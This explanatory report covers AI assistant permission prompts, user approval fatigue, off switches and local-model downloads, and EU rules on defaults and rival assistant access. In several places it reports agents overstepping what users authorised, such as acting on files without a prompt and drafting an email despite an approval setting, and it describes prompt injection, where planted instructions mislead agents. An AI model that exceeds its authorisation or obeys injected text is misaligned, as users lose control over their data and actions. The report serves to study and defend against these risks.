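The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in an August 2025 blog post, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI accepted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The best models have since become far harder to mislead, but no company can promise that its model will never follow instructions planted by an outsider.

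A small failure rate matters more when millions of people use an assistant. If one attempt in a thousand worked, an attacker who reached 100,000 assistants by email could expect about 100 successes. Real attackers have disadvantages that the tests leave out. They usually can't see the victim's conversation or practise on the exact task, and sending the same attack to many people makes it easier to detect and block. But they need few successes if each one gives them access to a mailbox.

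## Whether permission prompts give people control

A request for confirmation can stop a misled agent only if the user notices that something is wrong. Windows, Siri AI and Gemini all rely on people usually deciding well when the system asks them, for ordinary permissions as well as confirmations. Microsoft calls its plan for Windows "consent-first". Since the early years of smartphones, researchers have tested whether people do decide well when asked, and most of the results are discouraging.

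### What phone users noticed

In 2011, anyone who installed an Android app saw a list of what it could access, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. The survey included questions about what three of the permissions allowed an app to do, and only 3% of respondents got all three right.

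About a fifth of the laboratory participants knew about the warnings and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hoped that these people could protect other users by writing reviews. Reviews can work for an app that behaves much the same on every phone, but an assistant's behaviour depends on what each user asks for and keeps on the device.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied what apps did after users had granted them permissions. They modified Android to log each use of a permission, and 36 people used the modified phones for a week. The logs contained 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. In three-quarters of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running. Afterwards, participants looked at screenshots taken during 423 of the requests and learned what the app had been accessing. They said they would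 have blocked 35% of these requests, most often because they didn't see why the app needed the data.

Apps used the most sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages, 213 times an hour per person, so asking every time was impractical. The iPhone prompted people only the first time. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that someone might reasonably agree while using an app, then be surprised that it kept collecting data in the background. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a model that learns to detect when circumstances have changed and prompts the user again only then.

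### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best figures on agents come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

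The testers had less at stake than usual because the files weren't their own. Boredom in a paid session may also explain part of the decline, though people also get bored at work. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing the prompts.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Many of these rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety. Still, people evidently read a plan, which appears once and describes the work in terms they care about.

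Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports may understate the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study with 12 people, suggests that users can describe lapses in their oversight but may not recognise them as they happen.

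Some prompts also don't show enough for users to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without a prompt, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a request to run a set-up script approves everything in the script.

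### A simulated day with plain-language prompts

Built-in assistants could describe their actions in plainer words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tried this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and personal data. The day's tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

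| Who made the decisions | Prompts in the day | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 60% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for it.

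Yan's experiment can't explain why this group approved so many actions. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them. The experiment involved no real money or mail, and approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since many people might welcome an agent calling to confirm their flight. But participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, even though their levels of protection differed. A company may therefore learn little about how much control its users have by asking whether they feel in control.

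### Why agents make prompts harder

A system can ask for an ordinary app's permissions at installation because the developer already knows most of what the app will need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent often discovers what data it needs only during the task. It may also need so many items that asking about each would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

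Users can avoid repeated permission prompts by granting broad access, but that access also covers uses nobody foresaw. If someone lets an assistant read their messages to find a friend's address, and the permission doesn't end with the task, the assistant can read them again a week later to suggest a birthday present.

People also find it hard to tell what data a task requires. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what it could share with various tools. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants to watch for this. When participants mistakenly believed such data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Fewer than one in five participants made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data. Participants were more cautious with obviously sensitive details, and withheld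 Social Security numbers nearly half the time even when the task required them.

Experience with agents may not help much. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% said that they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed to do. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read something than change it. That rule makes sense for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but it works less well for a personal assistant because nobody can make a leaked message private again.

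Following an agent's actions is also difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people who kept switching between an agent's written plan and the screen it was operating, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

### Letting a model decide

A model could answer some of the questions for the user. Wu and colleagues built one that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and from those of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time, though a program that always shared data would have been right 69% of the time. The model would have shared data in 15.2% of cases where the user had refused.

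When the model answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user. The test also included only "always share" and "never share" answers. It left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

Wu and colleagues think that most people's preferences are consistent enough to learn. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the same study, instead emphasises how much preferences vary between people and, for each person, between situations. For one participant with very uneven preferences, the model was right only 49% of the time. A model that learns from past approvals also learns from careless ones, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

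Anthropic's auto mode instead uses a second model to check whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a somewhat worse result from an earlier test, in which it missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

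Auto mode became the default for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. The evidence suggests that auto mode protects users better than approving prompts without reading them, but doesn't establish that it protects them better than careful review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

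Users also need to know when a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session. Michael and Roesner ran these tests in May and June 2026, so the products may have changed. Of the 21 proposed systems, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

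### How many prompts a day

To compare the ways of asking, suppose someone gives an assistant ten tasks a day, and each task uses five kinds of data or apps. The ride to a friend's address, for example, might use the contacts, the chat, the location, the ride app and a payment card. Suppose also that the ten tasks together use six different kinds of data or apps, and that four of the tasks include one step that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a message.

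| When the assistant asks | Calculation | Prompts a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every use | 10 × 5 | 50 | The user stops reading |
| Once per task | 10 × 1 | 10 | The user can't foresee every step |
| Only before steps that are hard to undo | 4 × 1 | 4 | The assistant can read more than it needs |
| Once for each kind of access, which then lasts all day | 6 × 1 | 6 | Any other task that day can use the same access |
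| Never, because fixed rules say "allow" or "never" | 0 | 0 | The rules don't fit unusual cases |
| When the user's rules say "ask", as often as in Yan's experiment | 50 × 10.9 ÷ 18 | About 30 | Most decisions return to the user |

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per action when they had to approve every one, so 50 prompts would take less than seven minutes. The interruptions and loss of attention are probably a bigger problem than the time.

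The figure for time-limited access depends heavily on the limit. If access lasted only an hour and the user spread the ten tasks over ten different hours, the assistant would again show 50 prompts. A longer limit reduces the number of prompts but leaves more time for uses that the user didn't intend.

**Asking once per task** best matches how people think about what they want, and the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people take such questions seriously. The system could also treat the user's request as approval and skip the ten prompts. But a model would then have to decide what the request covers, the judgment that Anthropic's reviewing model most often got wrong.

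*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking the user to confirm any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's normal scope. Gemini, for example, hands control to the user before payment. To protect privacy, sending personal data to someone new should also count as irreversible, even if the assistant is only filling in a form. Otherwise, the assistant would give a shop a friend's address without asking, even though it would ask before buying a $5 coffee.

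Confirmation can also come too late. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often an agent should pause for a check, given that frequent checks waste time and late ones let mistakes accumulate. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks. The experiment tested error correction, so it doesn't show whether people would also catch misuse of their data.

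A combination of methods looks better than any single one. An assistant could ask once per task for access that ends with the task, and again before steps that are hard to undo, which would mean 14 prompts a day in the example. Fixed "never" rules could cover anything the user doesn't want under any circumstances. If the operating system enforces them, these rules still work when the user is tired or the agent is following a hidden instruction. People may need help setting them, though. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules.

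## Turning off the assistant and removing its local models

Some people don't want better prompts. They want the assistant off, and perhaps gone from the device. An off switch can do any of five things, and its label often doesn't make clear which:

1. **Hide the button.** The assistant disappears from its usual place but may still work elsewhere.
2. **Stop the feature.** The assistant no longer answers or acts.
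3. **Stop the collection of data.** The system gathers nothing new for the assistant.
4. **Delete stored data.** Old chats, snapshots and indexes go.
5. **Remove the files.** The app and any local model leave the device and free up its storage.

In March 2026, an iPhone owner who had turned off Apple Intelligence on iOS 26 found that "Learn from this App" was still on for nearly all of their dozens of apps (Andvari, 2026, *Do I have to turn off "Learn from this App" on every single app*). Another user had looked for a switch that covered all apps and found none. In iOS 27, each app still has its own setting, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, and a separate iCloud setting controls whether Siri shares what it has learned with the owner's other devices.

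| What "off" can mean | Copilot on Windows 11 | Apple Intelligence on iOS 27 | Gemini on Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button goes | Yes, if the user uninstalls the app | Partly, because Siri AI and the other features have separate settings | The shortcut goes if the user picks another default assistant or none |
| The feature stops | Only the app's own features | One feature at a time | Separate switches for screen reading, connected apps and screen automation |
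| Collection stops | Only through the app on that PC | Not entirely, because "Learn from this App" is separate | No, Google keeps new chats for about two months even with the history off |
| Stored data goes | Not from Microsoft's servers just because the app is gone | Users have to check saved Siri conversations separately | Users can delete their history, but not the copies that reviewers have read |
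| The files go | The app goes, but other Windows AI features stay | Storage use falls "over time" | Not through Gemini's chat and screen settings, because a separate system service supplies the local model |

Copilot is the easiest of the three to remove because it is an app. But Recall is a Windows feature that users have to remove separately, and the agent accounts and workspaces have their own switch.

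### Apple's missing switch

Until iOS 27, turning off Apple Intelligence in the settings also deleted its local models from the device (UW–Madison, *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*, 2026). The university described the feature as opt-in, but MacRumors' *Save 7GB of iPhone Storage Just by Toggling This Switch* reported that Apple had turned it on by default in iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3. Turning it off could free about 7 GB on each device.

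Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* reported that the first test version of iOS 27, in June 2026, lacked the switch for turning off Apple Intelligence. Svetlin, a member of the MacRumors forum, had kept Apple Intelligence off since iOS 18. After the update, the phone downloaded 9 GB of models without permission, and AI features such as Writing Tools became available, even though Siri was also off.

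This is one person's experience with a test version, but Apple's plans for the release changed in the same direction. In its June announcement, Apple wrote that the new features were for "users who enable Apple Intelligence". On its current support page, Apple describes them as "automatically available" on eligible devices that update to version 27.

People can still turn off much of Apple Intelligence. Quintet (2026), in *How to Turn Off Apple Intelligence*, found a "Turn Off Siri" option at the bottom of the Siri settings and a way to return to the older assistant, now called Siri Classic. Summaries of messages, emails and notifications each have a switch in a different part of the settings. Quintet expects the storage used to shrink over time after these features are turned off. McClure (2026), in *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?*, agrees that iOS 27 has made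 turning them off more complicated but still recommends it to people who need the space. Apple's support page lists the storage requirements but doesn't explain how to remove the models or how long that takes.

The models are also larger than before. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* that the storage requirement has almost doubled on the latest iPhones. Apple now lists a maximum of 14 GB for its newest devices, 8 GB for other supported iPhones, iPads and Macs, and 1.5 GB for the Apple Watch. On a 64 GB iPad, 8 GB is an eighth of the storage. An update can temporarily take up more space while the device downloads new models and removes the old ones.

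Deleting the models might break other companies' apps, shortcuts that people have built, and accessibility features that rely on Apple Intelligence to describe images to blind users. Apple could therefore argue that the models are now a shared part of the system. But most apps already have to work without them, because iOS 27 also runs on the iPhone 11, which doesn't support Apple Intelligence. For people who want the space back, a warning about what will stop working would be enough.

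### The model that Chrome downloads

Apple's models come with a system update, but an ordinary program can also download a local model. The best-documented case is Google's Chrome browser, which is not part of the operating system on a PC or Mac.

In April 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated study of websites. Nobody touched the mouse or keyboard in that profile, but six days later it contained a 4 GB file holding Gemini Nano, Google's small local model. Hanff reported this in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome created the model's folder on 24 April and moved the finished file into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome had also checked the computer's graphics hardware and memory to see whether it could run the model.

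Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the same file on one Mac, but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the reporter's own laptop shortly after a Chrome update. The reporter then deleted the folder on the first Mac, and the file was back within minutes.

According to Hanff, Chrome's servers specify which profiles should have the model, and the browser downloads whatever is missing. Deleting the file therefore works only until the next check, because Chrome has no record that the user refused the model.

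Google began rolling out a switch for Chrome's local model in February, and Engadget found it in the browser's system settings. Google told Engadget that turning the switch off removes the model and stops Chrome from downloading or updating it. Hanff was therefore wrong, at least about people who had received the switch, to write that home users could stop the downloads only by changing Chrome's hidden experimental settings or uninstalling the browser. Google also said that it had offered the model since 2024, that the model powers scam detection and developer tools without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it if the device runs low on resources.

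Google explained in its reply how to remove the model, but not why Chrome downloaded it without asking. Scam detection is the best argument for turning the model on by default, since the people most likely to fall for a scam are probably among the least likely to look for a setting. But the same model also runs a writing feature, which people could easily turn on when they want it. Google could have kept the default and still shown a notice before the download with a link to the switch, which someone who pays for mobile data by the gigabyte would want to see.

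Hanff also objects to the environmental impact, which he estimates at about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if 500 million devices download the file once, or 60 grams per device. Google hasn't published the number of devices, so 500 million is a guess.

Later that week, Hanff reported on That Privacy Guy that Google had removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from the description of the on-device models next to the switch. He suspects that the promise was false, that Google is about to change how the model works, or that its lawyers were nervous, but he offers no evidence that the model sent anything to Google. Even so, some people may have left the model on because of that promise, and they would have had to reread the settings to learn that Google had removed it.

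A visible AI button may have little to do with a local model. Hanff found that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends questions to Google's servers and doesn't use the 4 GB local model file. Users who turn off AI Mode therefore still have the file, and users who remove the file can still use AI Mode.

### When features return

Documented cases of an AI feature returning are less common than complaints about it, and they have different causes.

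In Chrome, the model came back because deleting its file doesn't change the setting. Svetlin had kept Apple Intelligence off for two years, but the switch then disappeared from the iPhone, with much the same result as if Apple had turned the feature back on. A company can also keep a switch but change what it covers, as Google did in July 2025 when it gave Gemini access to WhatsApp regardless of the activity setting.

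The evidence that updates reset people's choices is weaker. Gadget Hacks advises iPhone owners to check their Apple Intelligence setting after every update and mentions iOS 18.3.2, but it is not a very reliable source. For Copilot, an answer on Microsoft's question site names "repeated installation/uninstallation" as a possible cause of a slow PC but does not establish what reinstalls the app.

### What administrators can turn off

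A home user's choice lasts until that user or an update changes it. A company's administrator can make a choice that employees can't change. For example, Microsoft's Edge browser has a feature, off by default, that lets Copilot browse websites. Users can turn it on unless an administrator has disabled it by policy, according to Microsoft. Administrators can also set a policy as a recommendation, which users can override.

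Administrators don't always get the stronger tool, however. In April 2026, Microsoft released a policy called RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp. According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), it uninstalls Copilot only if three conditions hold:

- Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Microsoft's office software, is also installed.
- The user didn't install the Copilot app themselves.
- Nobody has opened the app in the last 28 days.

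Neowin called it very strange that administrators can remove the Copilot app only where people aren't using it anyway. An employee who opens Copilot once by accident delays the removal by four weeks. Employees can also reinstall the app afterwards, according to Techzine's *Microsoft offers IT admins a way to remove Copilot*.

The policy makes more sense as a way to remove duplicates, which is roughly how Microsoft presents it, since Microsoft wants each device to have a single Copilot app. Because of the first condition, an organization that wants no Copilot at all can't achieve that with this policy alone. The policy works on the Pro, Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Throws IT Admins a Bone With Ability to Remove Copilot*. Home users don't need it because they can uninstall the app themselves without waiting 28 days.

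An Apple product manager said in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that organisations can't choose to allow only the AI features that stay on the device, but can turn off individual features that may use Apple's servers or outside services such as ChatGPT. Private users also lack an on-device-only option, and digital rights campaigners have asked for one. Apple promised companies more controls for Siri AI in later test versions.

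Some settings only change how independently an assistant works. Copilot Cowork, the part of the Copilot app that carries out tasks such as sending email and managing files, asks before certain actions by default. Users can turn on a setting that lets it do some things automatically, such as opening tabs, taking screenshots and using web pages (Brink, 2026, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*). The setting can apply to one account or to everyone on the PC. Turning it off brings back the prompts but leaves Cowork running.

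Even with the setting on, Copilot should ask the user or hand over control before it makes a payment, sends a message, deletes files or submits personal information to an outside website. Personal information would include the friend's address in a ride booking.

Other parts of the Copilot app are harder for an ordinary user to turn off. For example, the app can open websites next to a chat. Brink's *Enable or Disable Web Browsing in Copilot app on Windows 11* (2026) describes a way to disable this, but it requires an administrator account and affects every user of the PC. Once the feature is disabled, links open in the normal browser.

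According to Collab365 Spaces, Cowork's browser tasks follow a company's existing rules for the Edge browser and company data. Administrators still have to decide whether employees can find Cowork and which plug-ins it may use.

### Firefox's single switch

Mozilla chose a simpler design for its Firefox browser. Version 148, released on 24 February 2026, has a switch called "Block AI enhancements". The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo: "AI should always be a choice – something people can easily turn off."

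The switch hides the AI features and stops them from working, and Firefox deletes any local models it has downloaded, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. It also blocks features that Mozilla hasn't released yet and the pop-ups that would advertise them. Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that these choices will stay in place across updates, whereas iPhone owners who had turned Apple Intelligence off had almost the opposite experience.

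People who want one feature, such as translation, can allow it and block everything else. Any new feature would then stay off until they allowed it.

The switch covers generative AI, which produces text or images, but not older kinds of machine learning that rank or classify things. It doesn't affect AI in websites or search engines. Browser extensions lose access to Firefox's own AI but can still contact an outside service. The switch also can't delete conversations from Firefox's chatbot sidebar that the chatbot's maker has stored.

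An off switch for AI is easier to provide in Firefox than in an operating system. When Mozilla described its switch, it covered five features: translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggestions for groups of tabs, summaries of links and the chatbot sidebar. Apple lists dozens of AI features, and some people depend on them. A blind person who turned off all of Apple's AI could lose the descriptions of images on the screen. Exceptions like Firefox's would solve most of that problem, since the person could keep the descriptions and block the rest.

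An operating system maker offering a general switch would also have to decide what counts as AI. Mozilla's distinction between generative AI and older methods is debatable, but it is published. Apple had a general switch until September, so one is possible.

### Checks without expert tools

Hanff needed a system log and some skill to reconstruct what Chrome had done. People without either can still check a fair amount:

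- **Compare the free storage** before and some days after turning a feature off. An immediate check may mislead on Apple devices, where models can take days to go and updates temporarily need extra room.
- **Look for the features themselves.** Svetlin knew that Apple Intelligence was back partly because Writing Tools had appeared.
- **Photograph the settings** before a major update and compare them afterwards. The missing promise in Chrome came to light through a comparison of this kind, after a Reddit user pointed it out to Hanff.
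- **Check whether a deleted model returns.** In Chrome the folder is called OptGuideOnDeviceModel. It is in a part of the disk that a Mac normally hides, so this takes a little patience.

These checks work for buttons, features and large files but are much less useful for data. A phone with 8 GB more free space may still have an index of its owner's messages, which could be too small to notice. Users also cannot see whether a company has deleted a chat from its servers. They can only look at the history the company shows them, which may be incomplete.

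Collab365 Spaces suggests that administrators run one browser task in Cowork with a small group, then check that it asked for approval as expected and that the task appears in the audit log, before they let everyone use it.

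## European rules on default settings and on access for rival assistants

European law partly determines whether a company may turn on an assistant without asking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations may do with personal data and favours default settings that collect little. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the largest digital platforms and requires the makers of some operating systems to give rival assistants the same access as their own. The DMA therefore gives more companies a way to reach a user's messages, if the user agrees, although the GDPR is meant to limit who handles them.

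### Consent and defaults

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must actively give it, so leaving a pre-ticked box alone isn't enough. Article 7 also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. By that standard, someone who enabled an assistant with one tap shouldn't have to search several settings pages to get rid of it, as iPhone owners now do with Apple Intelligence.

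An assistant that is on by default is not automatically unlawful. Companies can use someone's personal data without consent if they do so to perform a contract with that person, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. If a user asks Siri for the door code a friend texted, for example, Apple can argue that searching the messages is the service the user wanted.

Consent matters more for extras such as AI training. Article 7 of the GDPR casts doubt on consent that a company requires in exchange for a service that doesn't need the data. Until November 2026, people who wanted Gemini to search their Gmail had to leave on a setting that also covered training. If Google relied on consent for the training, this arrangement would have been hard to defend in the EU.

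Article 25 applies whichever legal ground a company uses. By default, the company may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. This limits how much it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Gemini's default of keeping chats for 18 months is an obvious one to check against this rule, since Gemini hardly needs an unrelated chat from last year to answer a question today. But companies describe their own purposes, and if Google says the purpose is to provide an assistant that remembers its user, a long history looks much more necessary.

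Article 25's rule on private defaults may also apply only partly to products that process data locally. It binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, while the GDPR merely encourages software makers to follow the same principle. Recall's snapshots stay on the PC, so Microsoft can argue that it only supplies a tool and that the user decides what to do with it.

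Under the older ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent to store information on someone's device, or to read what is there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. The 4 GB model that Chrome downloads without telling users seems to fall under this rule. Google might reply that scam detection is part of the browser people asked for, but the "strictly necessary" test is hard to meet.

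### The friend whose message the assistant reads

The GDPR also protects people who never use the assistant. It doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a user who shows a friend's message to an assistant doesn't break its rules. That exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant, so if the message reaches Google's servers, Google needs its own legal basis for processing it.

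Neither the user's consent nor the user's contract with Google can cover the friend, so Google would probably have to rely on a legitimate interest. It would weigh the user's wish to book a ride against the friend's expectation of privacy. Google could probably justify processing one address this way, but it would have more trouble justifying the other messages on the screen, which the task didn't require. If one of them mentioned the friend's illness, religion or politics, a legitimate interest alone wouldn't be enough, because the GDPR protects such information more strictly.

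A friend whose messages appear in a screenshot can object to the processing or ask for deletion, but only if they know about it. Companies that get personal data indirectly normally have to inform the person. They can skip this when it would take disproportionate effort, and a company that doesn't know who wrote the messages will probably use that exception.

### What data protection regulators have done

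The best-known enquiry concerned Recall. In May 2024, within days of Microsoft announcing the feature, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's version of the GDPR, said it was asking Microsoft about the safeguards for users' privacy. In June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be opt-in. The ICO had not ordered the change, and security researchers had published their findings by then, so the ICO's influence is hard to judge. No public fine or order over Recall appears to have followed.

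Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead supervisor for Google in the EU, opened an inquiry in September 2024 into PaLM 2, a predecessor of the Gemini models. The inquiry concerned whether Google had properly assessed the risks to people before using their data to develop the model, not how an assistant reads screens. There seems to be no published decision yet on Siri AI, Gemini's screen reading or Copilot's agents, and it is uncertain how regulators or courts would apply these rules to them.

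### Equal access under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA applies only to particular services of companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as gatekeepers. These services include Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Under Article 6(7), the maker of a designated operating system must let other companies use the same hardware and software features as its own services, free of charge. It may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the system, but must justify them. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% if it does so repeatedly.

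Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, doubts that the DMA applies to AI agents, because their business models differ. The Commission has largely avoided this problem for built-in assistants by designating the operating system, Android. Google must therefore open the features that Gemini uses, whether or not Gemini counts as a regulated service.

The European Commission (2026) opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify how Google should do this. Draft measures followed in April, with the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026), and a binding decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features in four groups:

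| Group | What a rival assistant should be able to use |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | A long press on the home button, and its own wake word even when the display is off |
| Context | App data stored on the phone, the contents of the screen, and live input from sensors such as the microphone and camera |
| Actions | The functions that apps offer, screen automation, and system settings |
| Resources | Google's local models, the rival's own local models, and running in the background |

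Google must offer all this on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. Most of it is due with Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. In the EU, these requirements should end the rule that reserves app functions for system assistants. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), people will be able to ask a rival assistant to book a taxi.

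The legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the April draft explains that the Commission measures rivals' access against what Google gives its own services, in this case Gemini. The decision therefore requires equal access but doesn't set how much access any assistant should have. Google could protect users better by restricting Gemini along with its rivals, for instance by ending every assistant's access to messages when a task ends. But it couldn't make users confirm each step a rival takes while Gemini acts freely, because the Commission forbids "additional user friction" for rivals.

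### Google's objections and the rivals' case

Google strongly opposed the decision, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a think-tank briefing published before the draft measures appeared, had also argued that the EU was making AI less secure.

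Google has a point, because a small company may have fewer people to defend its assistant against hidden instructions. But Gemini has been vulnerable to them too, as the calendar invitation attacks showed. Refusing rivals access to these features also doesn't keep their assistants off the phone, since some already ask users for accessibility permissions instead.

The argument for giving rival assistants access is based on competition. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, notes that people generally carry only one phone, so an AI company needs access to that phone to serve its owner. It adds that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android, and AI companies see these phones as their main way to reach users, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026).

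In response to security concerns, the Commission says that users decide which assistant gets which feature, and that the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, still apply. But people approve most requests, even dangerous ones, and regulators usually act only after something has gone wrong. The final decision therefore also lets Google check some rivals before they get access.

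### Who checks a rival, and who can refuse it

Google may require certification for five of the features: screen automation, app functions, system settings, central access to apps' stored data, and suggestions based on the user's context. It must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Each assessment may take at most four weeks.

The European Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants along with Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that Google approves these certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. Google, which makes a competing assistant, therefore has considerable influence over whether other assistants can work properly.

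| Who | What they can refuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Any of the features, for any assistant they install | They have to judge each request |
| The app's developer | Functions and stored data that they would rather not share | The Commission describes no veto over screen automation |
| Google | The five features, if an assistant fails the conditions | The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory |
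| A data protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | It usually acts afterwards |
| The friend in the chat | Nothing in advance | They can object only once they know |

Android 17 hides the calling assistant's name from apps, so the developer of a chat app may have to offer message search to every certified assistant or to none, rather than to Gemini alone.

Certification also doesn't cover live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which rivals get under the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google. This may change less than it seems, because ordinary Android apps can already request access to the camera, microphone and screen recording. But an assistant that fails certification could apparently still read a chat from the screen with its user's consent.

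The certification scheme is a marked change of policy, because the Commission now allows conditions on privacy and security for Android, as well as on the integrity of the system. In a March 2025 decision on how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' watches and headphones, the Commission held that a gatekeeper can't decide which companies deserve access. It also held that legislators had considered data protection and cybersecurity as grounds for restrictions, but had accepted only the integrity of the system. A gatekeeper therefore couldn't refuse a rival because of concerns about users' privacy.

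Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction" and thinks the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be a good reason, because an AI agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read a stranger's email and follow the instructions in it.

The conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which leaves Google to choose the test and the pass mark. It would be fairer if Gemini had to pass the same test, run by someone Google didn't choose.

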